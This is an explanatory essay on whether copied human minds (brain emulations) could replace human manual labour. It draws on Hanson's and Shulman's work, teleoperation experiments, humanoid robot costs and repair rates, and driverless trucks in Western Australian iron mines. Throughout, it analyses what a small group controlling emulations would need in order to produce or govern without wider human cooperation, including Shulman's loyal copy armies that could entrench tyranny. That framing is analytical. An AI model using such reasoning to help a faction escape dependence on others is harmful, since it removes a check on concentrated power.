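# Emulated expert workforces and their dependence on robots and human manual labour

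## What copied minds can and cannot do without bodies

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave and work as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Futurists and science fiction writers have long discussed the idea, usually calling it uploading. A few economists and philosophers have taken it seriously because emulations, unlike living brains, could be copied. An emulation is a file plus the hardware that runs it, so with enough computers, whoever holds the file could turn one engineer who took thirty years to train into ten thousand in an afternoon.

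Ten thousand emulated engineers could design a power station in full detail, but people or robots would still have to build it. This matters most for a small group who control the emulations and their computers and who may want to produce things, or govern, without wide cooperation. Rulers and employers have always needed other people's work. A copied workforce (many running copies of one or a few emulated people, employed as workers) might free them from needing office staff, but they would still need manual labour, which here means any work, skilled or unskilled, that requires a body on the spot.

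### Emulation and copying

"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters to employers because much of what a good technician knows is never written down.

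Emulating a brain requires recordings of its activity while alive, a map of its structure down to the synapses (the connections between neurons), and a computer model that combines the two and connects them to a real or virtual body. Mapping destroys the brain, because researchers preserve it in chemicals after death, slice it and image every slice. As of September 2026, the largest brain map by number of neurons was a male fruit fly's, with about 166,000, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remained out of reach. A wiring map alone is also not enough for an emulation. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that it gives the number of connections between neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell.

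Everything written about copied workers rests on an assumption, and the economist Robin Hanson has done the most to work out what would follow from it. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined a contract lawyer who exists as software and agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school. If even a few such lawyers agree to be copied on these terms, wages for contract law fall to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers end up as copies of the one who accepts it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extended this to a whole economy of "ems", his term for emulations, in which most wages go to copies of about a thousand people.

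Two other features make copies cheap. The hardware cost of an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so an owner can run one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed for about the same money. An owner can also save a rested, well-briefed mind and start each workday from that file. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that also rests for sixteen.

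In a talk that shares the book's title, *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. Each morning a thousand copies set off, each does one two-hour job, and only one copy continues to the next day. The plumber can be copied for the price of computing, but the robot bodies that do the jobs have to be manufactured. A thousand two-hour jobs require 2,000 hours of physical work. If robots worked around the clock, with no travel time and customers who accepted visits at any hour, 84 bodies could do that work in a day. Doing all the jobs at once would take a thousand bodies.

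### Hanson on bodies and physical work

In 1994, Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. With only "very crude fingers and eyes or ears", however, it could earn a living writing novels or doing mathematics. Better android bodies or virtual reality might later let uploads do most jobs. Until then, uploads would be at a disadvantage against ordinary workers because they lacked ordinary bodies, which would limit how many workers they could displace. Hanson added in a footnote that janitors' jobs should therefore be safe for longer than programmers'.

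He also expected physical objects and processes to remain a big part of useful work for a long time. He thought the human brain seems especially good at handling the physical world compared with the software people write, and concluded that many uploads would stay familiar with that world for a long time. This skill counts in favour of emulations, because an emulated electrician already knows how to strip a cable in a cramped ceiling and what a loose terminal feels like, and lacks only the arm. Experiments with remote-controlled robots can partly show how much of that skill would survive the move to a metal arm.

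Hanson suggested several ways for uploads to act physically. An upload could live inside a robot body, which might be very small if the mind ran very fast. Or its brain could stay in one place and control distant bodies over a fast link, seeing and sometimes feeling through their sensors, which is called teleoperation. He thought teleoperation would be economical only over distances where communication is cheap relative to brain hardware. He added that speed would be of limited use at first, because the physical processes that uploads managed would run at a pace suited to ordinary humans.

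By the time of the book, Hanson had a rough division of labour in mind. He told io9 that some ems would assemble or clean things in robotic bodies sized and shaped for the task, while most would do work such as engineering or finance at desks in virtual offices. The share of workers at desks is a poor guide to how much their work depends on everyone else. Hanson's em cities are dense blocks of hot computers, with cooling pipes taking up about half their volume. If one worker in fifty maintained the pipes, the other forty-nine would depend on that worker to keep running.

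Physical production also determines how fast an em economy grows. Hanson expects such an economy to double in size every few weeks. He bases this estimate partly on the historical trend in growth rates and partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in machines, and hardly at all on how long it takes to copy a mind.

Hanson's earlier and later views are in some tension. In 1994 he treated a shortage of robot bodies as a reason why janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that all humans would quickly have to retire, because ems are so similar to people that if they are better at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all. That is a fair inference about minds, but it applies to janitors and pipe-fitters only if robot bodies are about as cheap and plentiful as the minds. His method probably explains the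 change. He says in the talk that he describes the world after the transition because transitions are harder to predict, and by then factories can presumably make enough bodies. A small group trying to do without human workers would have to get through the transition itself, which he doesn't describe.

Hanson's scenario also assumes that ems arrive while other artificial intelligence is less than halfway to human ability, which leaves plenty of physical work that only an emulated mind could guide. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* objects that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, sooner than Hanson's guess of a century for emulation. If AI does come first, the small group is better off, because software may be driving many of the robots before anyone has emulated a brain.

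### An army of copies

Carl Shulman extended the argument from the market to government. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. His procedure starts from the saved state of a person with suitable loyalties. Examiners give copies psychological tests, observe them in staged situations, and inspect the software directly. Each working copy serves for a short time, and a fresh copy from the same file replaces it before its views can drift. He argues that copies made this way could staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", with billions of copies and perhaps one for every other resident. He thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but could equally well make a tyranny permanent.

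If this worked, it would remove one of the oldest limits on rulers, which is that soldiers and clerks may refuse. But replacing clerks is different from replacing soldiers. Reading files, watching camera feeds and deciding whom to arrest are remote work, which a person can do entirely through a computer. Making the arrest is manual labour, and Shulman does not say who or what would do it. In the abstract he describes emulations as substituting for human labour in almost every economic niche, but in the introduction he describes them as substituting for humans in almost any cognitive task, which excludes most manual labour. His example of a nuclear war has a similar gap. A power made up of superorganisms can tolerate losing 90 percent of its members because it can replace them once new hardware exists, but somebody would have to build that hardware in a country that had just lost most of its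 inhabitants.

The paper makes an interesting suggestion about where a ruler could find a million reliable officers. It offers no support yet for the idea that the ruler could also find a million soldiers who can physically serve on the ground, though it is a short sketch and its subject is loyalty.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared loyalty is worth its drawbacks, because property, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains from coordination. He also warns that a workforce of brief copies of one central mind would lose whatever each copy learned on its own task, since there may be no easy way to merge the lessons back. He does not discuss bodies either, but his second objection seems to apply especially to physical work. A maintenance technician who reverts to a saved state every evening would forget that a particular pump leaks in cold weather. The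 group could keep her running and accept that her opinions will change with experience, or reset her and rely on good notes.

### Three ways to act on the world

A copied mind that needs something moved, repaired or guarded can direct a human worker, operate a machine itself, or leave the job to a robot that runs on simpler software.

Directed labour is physical work by people who follow step-by-step instructions from an expert mind or an AI. Copying helps a great deal here, because every labourer can have a private expert watching through a camera and talking in his ear. The group then needs fewer skilled workers, though it may need just as many workers in total, and they can still walk out.

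When the emulation operates the machine itself, by teleoperation or from inside a robot body, there are no human operators who could walk out. Each machine occupies one mind for as long as it works, but this hardly matters because minds are so cheap to copy. The limits are the number and quality of the machines and the delay on the link. Delay matters more for faster minds. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality, and the same reasoning applies to moving a robot's hand. A human reaction takes roughly a tenth of a second. At a thousand times human speed, it takes a tenth of a millisecond, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back.

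A robot that runs on simpler software, such as a driverless truck or a welding arm on a production line, needs an emulated mind only when it gets stuck. A few copies could therefore look after a large fleet and spend the rest of their time designing better machines. How far the copies can rely on such robots depends on how much disorder the software can handle, and on whether the group has general-purpose robots, which can take on new physical tasks without being rebuilt, or only single-purpose machines.

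A real site would probably combine directing people, operating machines and leaving work to software. The machines wear out, and someone then has to make and fit spare parts using the same three methods. This chain of dependence ends either with human workers or with a set of machines that can make all of its own parts.

### Four kinds of independence

How much of that chain the group has to own depends on what it wants. If it only wants to keep its computers running for a while, such as through a strike or a siege, the physical work is modest. It has to maintain power and cooling, swap failed components, stop leaks and keep intruders out. Stockpiles of spare parts and fuel also help, because other people have already done the manual labour of producing them. A few capable robots or a dozen loyal technicians might be enough until the stockpiles run out.

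Maintaining the computers indefinitely is a much larger undertaking. Every chip eventually fails, and the replacement comes from a factory that needs chemicals, electricity, spare parts and specialised tools, most of them from other factories. The group reaches self-sufficiency when its digital minds and machines can maintain themselves and grow with no human labour. A useful measure of progress towards this is closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make. High closure can mislead, because a system that makes 99 percent of its parts by weight but has to buy its chips still depends on whoever sells them. A group that keeps buying what it cannot make has an easier task, but it still relies on human workers employed by its suppliers.

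To expand, the group would have to build new computers and robots as well as replace old ones. If the equipment lasts ten years, keeping the stock constant means replacing a tenth of it each year. Doubling the stock in a year means building at least as much again as already exists, which is more than ten times the work. The group could make the extra minds almost instantly, but they would have no computers to run on until someone had dug the foundations and connected the power.

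Controlling a population takes a different kind of work. Patrols, searches, arrests and guard duty happen where people live, and the amount needed depends on how many people there are and how hostile they are, not on the number of computers. Existing armies and police forces give some idea of the scale. Control neither requires self-sufficiency nor follows from it. A group whose machines need no outside help might have no power outside its own site, while a group that can police a country can pay or force the inhabitants to do the mining and repairs, as long as they do not all stop at once.

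## Robots controlled by people, as a test of a human mind in a machine body

Teleoperated robots already let a human mind control a machine body. When a person in a headset and gloves makes a robot pour tea, the person supplies the judgement and experience. If the robot spills the tea, the fault most likely lies in its arm, its sensors or the connection. An emulation of that person would have the same mind and need much the same arm, so these robots are the closest existing thing to a trial of emulations in physical jobs.

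In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) treats teleoperation and emulation as stages of one process. He describes a harness that relays everything a distant robot sees, hears and feels to its wearer, and makes the robot copy the wearer's movements. He then imagines electronics replacing the wearer's failing brain bit by bit, until the mind controlling the robot is a program.

The comparison is imperfect because an emulation should do better than a remote operator in several ways. It could run on a computer beside the robot, which would remove nearly all the delay. Once someone had worked out how to feed the robot's signals directly into the modelled nerves, it would need no gloves or headset. One copy could practise with a particular robot for years, and every later copy made from it would start with the skill. An emulation could also run faster than a living brain.

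Other differences favour the human operator, who still has a biological body. Moravec notes that people deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so an emulation would need constant bodily sensation, real or simulated. Today's human operators also rely on other people to build and maintain their robots, and a small group trying to do without manual workers would lose those mechanics too.

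### The Avatar XPRIZE finals

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million competition, tested teleoperated robots in public in November 2022. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023) reports that the teams could not operate their own robots, so members of the judging panel operated them from a separate room after 45 minutes of training. The operators had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in a fixed order, on a course made to look like a distant planet.

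The twelve best teams all completed the first four tasks, which involved driving to a desk, talking to a person there and throwing a switch. Completion rates fell steadily on the later tasks. Operators picked out a full canister from empty ones by its weight in 79 percent of runs, removed a screw with a power drill in 42 percent, and found and retrieved a rough stone by touch alone in 25 percent. Some of the decline came from runs that ended before the later tasks. Of the operators who reached the drill, 67 percent succeeded, as did 60 percent of those who reached the stones.

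Four of the seventeen teams finished the whole course. The winner, NimbRo from the University of Bonn, took 5 minutes 50 seconds, an average of 35 seconds a task. Behnke and colleagues think a physically present person would not have been much faster, though they give no human time. The next three finishers took about 11, 21 and 25 minutes. Capable human minds controlled all of these robots, so much of the difference in times must come from the machines and their controls, although some judges may have been better operators than others.

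*Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) examines why runs failed. A gripper with two parallel jaws can hold a drill but can hardly press its trigger at the same time. Operators also had trouble seeing the trigger, which was black against a black background. Two teams tried walking on two legs, without success, and one of their robots failed catastrophically after a collision. Some teams were slow to press the emergency stop, which would have ended their run, and their robots were too badly damaged for a second attempt. Behnke and colleagues report that in about a third of runs the robot took a long time to start moving. Network trouble was the most common single cause of failure, and an emulation running inside the robot would avoid it.

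Hauser and colleagues also compared the teams' equipment with their scores. Teams whose controls pushed back on the operator's arm when the robot's arm met resistance completed about three more tasks than the rest. However, the analysis covered only sixteen teams, and those with arm feedback also got better ratings for picture and sound, which arm feedback cannot improve. They were probably just better prepared. The number of fingers on the robot's hand made no significant difference. Pollen Robotics came second with three-fingered grippers that the operator opened and closed with one button.

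### The same work by hand and by robot

The XPRIZE shows which tasks operators could finish, but it gives little idea of how much slower they were than people using their own hands. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) measured this for a simulated eye operation. Sixteen people, ranging from eye surgeons to novices, had to touch five targets on an artificial retina with the tip of an instrument, both by hand and through a robot that held the same instrument in the same opening.

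Every participant reached all five targets, both by hand and through the robot, without injuring the simulated eye. By the fourth trial the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds through the robot. The delay between the operator's movement and the robot's was under ten milliseconds, too short to explain the difference. The robot could turn the instrument at only 1.5 degrees a second, because it lost accuracy above that speed, while people's hands reached peaks of 14.4 degrees a second. With the robot, the instrument's tip travelled a somewhat shorter path at about a quarter of the speed, which accounts for the whole threefold difference in time.

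Practice was still helping when the experiment stopped, with the robot's times falling by about 27 seconds per trial. An emulation with years of practice would presumably stop hesitating, but the speed limit would still apply. The robot's one clear advantage was that it shrank every hand movement by a factor of three. Hoxha and colleagues calculate that hand tremor would move the tip by less than two thousandths of a millimetre, compared with 38 thousandths reported for unassisted surgery.

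A retina probe is a thin stick, which a robot can hold as well as a person can. For ordinary chores the robot has to replace the hand too, and the gap between robot and person is wider. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bare hands with four ways of controlling a pair of robot arms. It timed ten household tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, with 40 attempts at each. For each method, the table adds up the average time for one successful attempt at each task.

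| Method | Time for all ten tasks | Successes in 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 137 seconds | 397 |
| Virtual-reality controls | 1,465 seconds | 309 |
| Model arms that the robot copies | 1,090 seconds | 328 |
| Model arms that also pass back force | 990 seconds | 360 |
| Model arms with force and software that resists likely mistakes | 844 seconds | 394 |

On individual tasks the robot took between about 4 and 17 times as long as bare hands. Only three operators did the tasks by hand and in virtual reality, but they all had at least three months' experience of teleoperation. Better controls cut the total time by more than 40 percent and almost eliminated failures. An emulation wired directly to the robot might do better still. Even with the better controls, the robot took about six times as long as bare hands overall, because of some mixture of slow arms, clumsy hands and imperfect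 controls that the experiment cannot separate.

This slowness increases the number of robots needed. A robot that works at a sixth of human speed for twenty hours a day does as much as a person does in three hours and twenty minutes. Replacing one labourer on an eight-hour shift would therefore take two or three robots, even if every emulation controlling them were as skilled as the labourer.

### Convenience stores with operators in Manila

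Remote operators have also been doing ordinary paid work for several years. Since 2022, the Tokyo company Telexistence has installed drink-stocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. About 60 people in a Manila office monitor them, according to a Rest of World article quoted by Human Progress. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a headset and uses joysticks to pick it up. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that the workers earn $250 to $315 a month and step in about 4 percent of the time. When the service began, Telexistence told the South China Morning Post that the robots could work unaided 98 percent of the time.

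If these percentages refer to minutes, one operator could just keep up with 25 robots at the higher rate or 50 at the lower, as long as two robots never got stuck at once. According to the French site Aruco, one operator can supervise about 50 robots at most. Simpler software therefore already does most of the routine work, and a person handles the difficult cases. An emulated workforce, if one existed, could take over the Manila office's work immediately.

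The saving in physical work is more modest. Robotics and Innovation reports Telexistence's estimate that each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day. If each store has one robot, 300 robots save 300 to 900 hours a day. Sixty operators on forty-hour weeks work about 340 hours a day, some of which they spend training the software that may replace them. The arrangement makes sense because the operators' wages are low. Emulated operators might cost almost nothing, but each robot would still save only one to three hours of work a day, partly because a shop has a limited number of drinks to put out and its robot cannot go and do something else.

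### Hands, touch and force control

A person picking up a wine glass squeezes just hard enough to hold it and tightens their grip a little if they feel it slip. Many robot grippers instead use position control, which closes the fingers to a set width. If the glass is two millimetres wider than expected, the fingers keep pressing until the glass breaks or the gripper can push no harder. Force control sets how hard the fingers press, which requires measuring the force they are applying.

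Small motors are weak, so designers of robot hands often gear them down by 100 or 200 to 1, and friction in the gears then stops light forces at the fingertips from reaching the motor. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes a different design for the company's household humanoid. Motors in the forearm pull the fingers by tendons, at ratios of about 5 or 15 to 1, so a push on a finger travels back to the motor and can be detected there. Sensors in the skin measure pressure, its location and any sideways pull. Each hand, with its wrist, has 25 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), compared with about 27 for a human hand.

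1X, which is selling the robot and promises that it will work by itself, claims that with these hands, data is the only barrier to what it can do. But *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites a WIRED report that engineers had programmed some of the demonstrated movements in advance or controlled them remotely. For emulations, though, a remotely controlled demonstration is better evidence than an autonomous one, because it shows that the hand can do the job when a human mind controls it. A movement programmed in advance shows much less, and it isn't clear which movements were programmed and which were remotely controlled.

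The roboticist Rodney Brooks, among the best-known doubters, argues that human dexterity depends on a very rich sense of touch, and that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record the signals involved. AI systems learn physical skills from recorded examples, so in his view they have no data for learning dexterity. Clara Collier summarises his argument as the interviewer in Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026).

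Half of this argument doesn't apply to an emulation. An emulated electrician learned to use her fingers in childhood, from the real signals, so she doesn't need anyone's recordings. But the lack of sensors could trouble her more than it would an AI, because her brain expects detailed sensation from a fingertip and a robot hand would give her something much cruder. She might feel as if she were working in thick gloves until she adapted, and some tasks might never feel natural.

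Collier also gives the usual reply that robots can make up for missing senses with different ones. Cameras in driverless cars cannot do everything an eye does, but the cars can also carry lidar and radar. A robot hand might add infrared to a simple pressure sensor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, goes further and argues that the hardware is already good enough. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch.

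Binder writes about AI that can do all human cognitive work, but his examples suit emulations even better, because a human mind was in control in all of them. But an amputee with a hook usually has one good hand, and operators used the early manipulators in places too dangerous for people, so it mattered little that they were slow. The examples show that a crude hand can do skilled work, but they don't show how much it can do in a day.

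*SwapBot* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea of compensating for a robot's poor hands. It describes a robot whose operators can swap its hand for a tool suited to the job and see the contact forces displayed as an image. Twelve people of differing skill used it for brushing and cutting. They were faster, succeeded more often and found the work less tiring than with a general-purpose teleoperation system. The study covered only two tasks, but the result fits Binder's suggestion that tools for robots should attach directly to the arm. The XPRIZE drill, for example, was hard to use because its trigger was designed for a human finger.

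A group that builds a factory from scratch can choose tools that suit its robots. If it takes over an existing factory, the valves, cable clips and door handles will be made for people and placed within their reach, and refitting them is itself manual labour.

### Cotra and Lee on brains and bodies

Cotra, who works at the AI research organisation METR, thinks that humanoid robots are not yet very useful mainly because they have bad brains. She believes the same was true of driverless cars. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, emphasises their bodies more. He grants that current robots can walk, see and pick things up, but he doubts that their hands come close to a person's and thinks their durability is even worse. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

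Lee's favourite example is Starship's delivery robots, very simple boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university six years before the debate, he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough, and suspects that maintenance costs and the effort of making them reliable held them back.

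Cotra and Lee are both talking about AI, but their disagreement matters at least as much for emulations, because an emulated technician would be the kind of brain that Cotra thinks the robots lack. If she is right, copying a few good technicians would remove much of the obstacle, even if AI had stopped improving. On Lee's view, the copies would still face most of it.

The teleoperation evidence seems to support Cotra on whether a robot can do a task at all. With people controlling them and good force feedback, the arms that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, even though the hardware was clearly unlike a human hand. The evidence favours Lee on speed, since the same arms took six times as long. It is very weak evidence about durability, because most of these trials lasted a few minutes and a robot could pass every one of them and still wear out in a month.

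Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. The main remaining disagreement is about cost and repair. Cotra wants to know whether $100 million could buy a really good robot hand. If it could, good hands are missing because nobody expects to profit from them, and a small group with other motives might pay for them anyway.

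Market demand is also a misleading guide to how useful humanoids would be to a group without human labour. Lee points out that a factory rarely needs a humanoid, because a simpler machine can do 90 percent of a task if a person puts the box of parts next to it. The humanoid then has to compete with the person who carries the box. A group trying to manage without that person might buy robots that no ordinary factory would.

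### Production, price and repair

Humanoid robots are cheap compared with the work they might do, but still rare. In the debate, Cotra puts output at roughly 10,000 a year and rising. Binder says that Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. 1X's NEO costs $20,000. It was on sale by October 2026, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still had to control it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 钟 reports that its battery lasts about four hours.

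Orders have outpaced production. Mentat's *NEO* says that buyers reserved more than 10,000 of the robots in five days. By July 2026, 1X had made hundreds of its new hands and said it had the capacity to make 10,000 that year, enough for 5,000 robots. If a group acquired a whole year's world output, on Cotra's figure, and ran every robot for twenty hours a day at a sixth of human speed, the robots would do the work of about 4,200 people on eight-hour shifts. How fast production could grow depends on the factories, which a later section discusses.

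Price is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work, assuming it is as fast as the person. At a sixth of the speed it would need 6,000 hours, or about eight months without a break, which would still be an excellent investment for most businesses if the robot lasted that long.

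Little evidence has been published on how quickly robots wear out. 1X says its wrist joints have passed well over two million test cycles under heavy load. If a wrist moves once every two seconds, two million cycles is about 1,100 hours, or a month and a half of continuous work. The joints may last much longer than the test did. But a robot has dozens of joints, as well as cables, sensors and a battery, and a failure in any of them can stop the work.

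Without human mechanics, robots would have to repair each other. If a robot runs for H hours between failures and each repair takes r hours of robot labour, every hour of running creates r/H hours of repair work, so robots spend a fraction r/H of their time on repairs. With 100 hours between failures and 10 hours per repair, that fraction is 10 percent. If r equalled H, the robots would spend all their time on repairs.

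Slow robots make this much worse because they are also slow at repairs. A repair that takes a person 10 hours would take 60 at a sixth of human speed. With failures every 100 hours, repairs would use 60 percent of robot time. The robots would work at the same slow speed in the remaining 40 percent, so each hour of robot time would yield as much useful work as a person does in four minutes. If failures came every 1,000 hours instead, repairs would take 6 percent, and the yield would more than double to over nine minutes, even if the robots got no faster.

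Lee says that if an AI needed only a thousand robots, it could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing them, but he expects it would need far more. Repairs take up the same share of time for a thousand robots as for ten million, but parts are harder to supply for the larger number. A warehouse might hold enough motors to keep a thousand robots running for years, while ten million would need factories making parts continuously. Designing robots with forearms that unclip in a few minutes would cut repair time sharply but use up more forearms.

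Some repairs also need the abilities that poor robots lack. Replacing a broken finger tendon is fiddly work, and if no robot on site can do it, the average repair time doesn't matter. The small group would need either a better robot kept for such jobs or a human with good eyesight.

### Fast minds and slow bodies

An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would find an ordinary robot body maddening, because the motors would still move at their usual speed. Reaching for a screwdriver, which takes about a second, would feel like it took more than a minute and a half.

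A fast mind can save the time that operators spend hesitating. In the eye-surgery experiment, operators were neither aiming nor advancing the instrument for about 40 percent of the time. They may have been looking, planning or shifting their grip. Eliminating all of those pauses would have cut the median time through the robot from 111 seconds to about 67, still well above the 37 seconds that people took by hand. Any further reduction would have required a faster robot or a shorter path, however fast the mind ran. A fast emulation could rehearse at its own pace in a simulation, provided the simulation modelled friction and contact accurately, but rehearsal with a real arm would take as long as it takes anybody.

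A fast mind could, however, look after many bodies in turn. At a hundred times human speed, it might spend a tenth of a second with each of a hundred robots and return to the first after ten seconds. Each visit would feel ten seconds long to the mind, enough to check progress and give the next instruction. The robots would have to be safe unattended between visits, so this would suit drilling or stacking better than balancing on a ladder. If robots needed help only 4 percent of the time, as in the Japanese shops, one such mind could in principle serve 2,500.

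Running one fast mind to control a hundred robots would cost about the same as running a hundred copies at normal speed, and each copy could watch one robot without interruption. The fast mind's advantage would be in coordination, because it would remember what all hundred robots were doing and nobody would have to brief anyone else.

The other way to use a fast mind is to shrink the body. Hanson calculated in 1994 that a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could carry its own brain and make movements about 260 times faster than a person. It would be about 260 times shorter than an adult, so its hands, moving at the same speed as a person's, would have that much less distance to cover. The brain would depend on nanomechanical computers, which nobody has built. It would use about 16 watts, so Hanson suggested that such a creature would glow in air or live underwater to keep cool.

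Bodies that small might be very good at assembling small parts or inspecting the inside of a machine, but they would be useless for most of the heavy work that computers depend on. Strength depends roughly on the cross-section of a muscle, or of whatever replaces it, so it falls with the square of height. If a person can lift 50 kilograms, a body 260 times shorter can lift less than a gram, and lifting a 50-kilogram bag of cement would take nearly 70,000 of them.

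## Mines and freight with driverless vehicles

Much heavy work doesn't require hands. A truck that carries 300 tonnes of rock, for example, only needs to be steered. Mining companies have used ordinary software to drive such trucks since the late 2000s, and their sites give a rough idea of how many people an emulated workforce would still need once nobody had to drive. The iron ore mines of Western Australia are the most useful case, because they produce more than a third of the world's iron ore and their owners started automating early.

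### Greater Nammuldi and its control room

Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine lies in the Pilbara, a remote region about two hours' flight north of Perth. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes more than 50 trucks following set courses around its open pits with nobody on board. A car can enter the trucks' part of the mine only if it carries a high-accuracy GPS unit, and a controller checks by radio that it appears on the system. The software then draws a virtual bubble around the car, and any truck that comes near it slows down or stops. Lasers and radar on the trucks detect obstacles that aren't recorded in the system, such as a rock fallen from the truck in front.

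These conditions make driving much easier than it is on a public road. Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that haulage suits automation because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment, while blasting and maintenance are less predictable. But the BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks fail to handle rough roads, and others have lost traction on wet ones.

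Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, watch the trucks. They also oversee nearly 40 autonomous drills and remotely operate processing plant and port equipment. When the BBC visited, more than 360 trucks, or 84 percent of the fleet across Rio's 17 Pilbara mines, were driverless. Each truck controller looks after about 25 trucks, so about 15 controllers on duty could have handled all the driverless ones. Evans now puts the driverless share above 90 percent.

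Rio Tinto moves ore on driverless trains 2.4 kilometres long. According to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, staff in Perth set the route, and computers on the train and in the control centre do the rest. A round trip averages 800 kilometres and takes about 40 hours. Rio Tinto also no longer has to drive train crews almost 1.5 million kilometres a year by road for mid-journey changeovers. When a remote site needs fewer workers, less labour is needed to transport, house and feed them.

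About 400 people are still at the Greater Nammuldi mine at any one time. They fly in, work for four to eight days and fly home. Some operate excavators, loaders and bulldozers from the cab, or drive the few manual trucks and water carts. Others load explosives into the drilled holes, survey the pits, change tyres taller than a person, service the machines, or cook and clean. The 50 driverless trucks need about two controllers in Perth. Replacing them with copies of one emulated controller would barely change the work of the 400 people on site.

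Driverless trucks also create some new jobs at mines. S&P Global reported that BHP expected to add up to 60 roles to keep the pits running when it converted 41 trucks and about 180 other pieces of equipment at its South Flank mine. One such role is the pit technician, who supports the trucks from inside the mine. Fortescue's job advertisement *AHS Pit Technician* offers a roster of eight days on, six off, seven nights on and seven off.

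WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025) shows why mines with driverless trucks still need people on site. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact with the network, but everyone assumed that the trucks themselves had lost it. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, its safety bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and set off, just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. An emulated controller who knew the system thoroughly might have spotted the danger, but she could not have boarded the truck or repaired the trailer.

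In a similar incident on the railway, a driverless train ran into the back of a broken-down one while workers were repairing its front end. The workers got out before the impact, but they had been in danger because driverless trains still needed people to repair them on the track.

Safety has improved overall. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024).

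### Workers per tonne of ore

The year 2010 is a reasonable baseline for comparing employment, because slides from Rio Tinto (2014) date the opening of the Perth control centre to 2010 and the deployment of driverless trucks to 2012. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum counted 27,537 people in iron ore in 2010, according to its *Western Australian Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2010* (2011). Later figures come from the same department's *Western Australian Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2013–14* (2014) and from the *Western Australian Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2024–25* (2026), published by its successor, the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration.

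| Year | Iron ore, million tonnes | Workers on site | Tonnes per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 391 | 27,537 people | 14,200 |
| 2013–14 | 631 | 61,306 people | 10,300 |
| 2024–25 | 864 | 65,496 full-time equivalents | 13,200 |

Output per worker was slightly lower in 2024–25 than before the driverless trucks arrived. Iron ore employment then rose again, to a record 67,678 full-time equivalents in 2025–26, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Economic indicators*.

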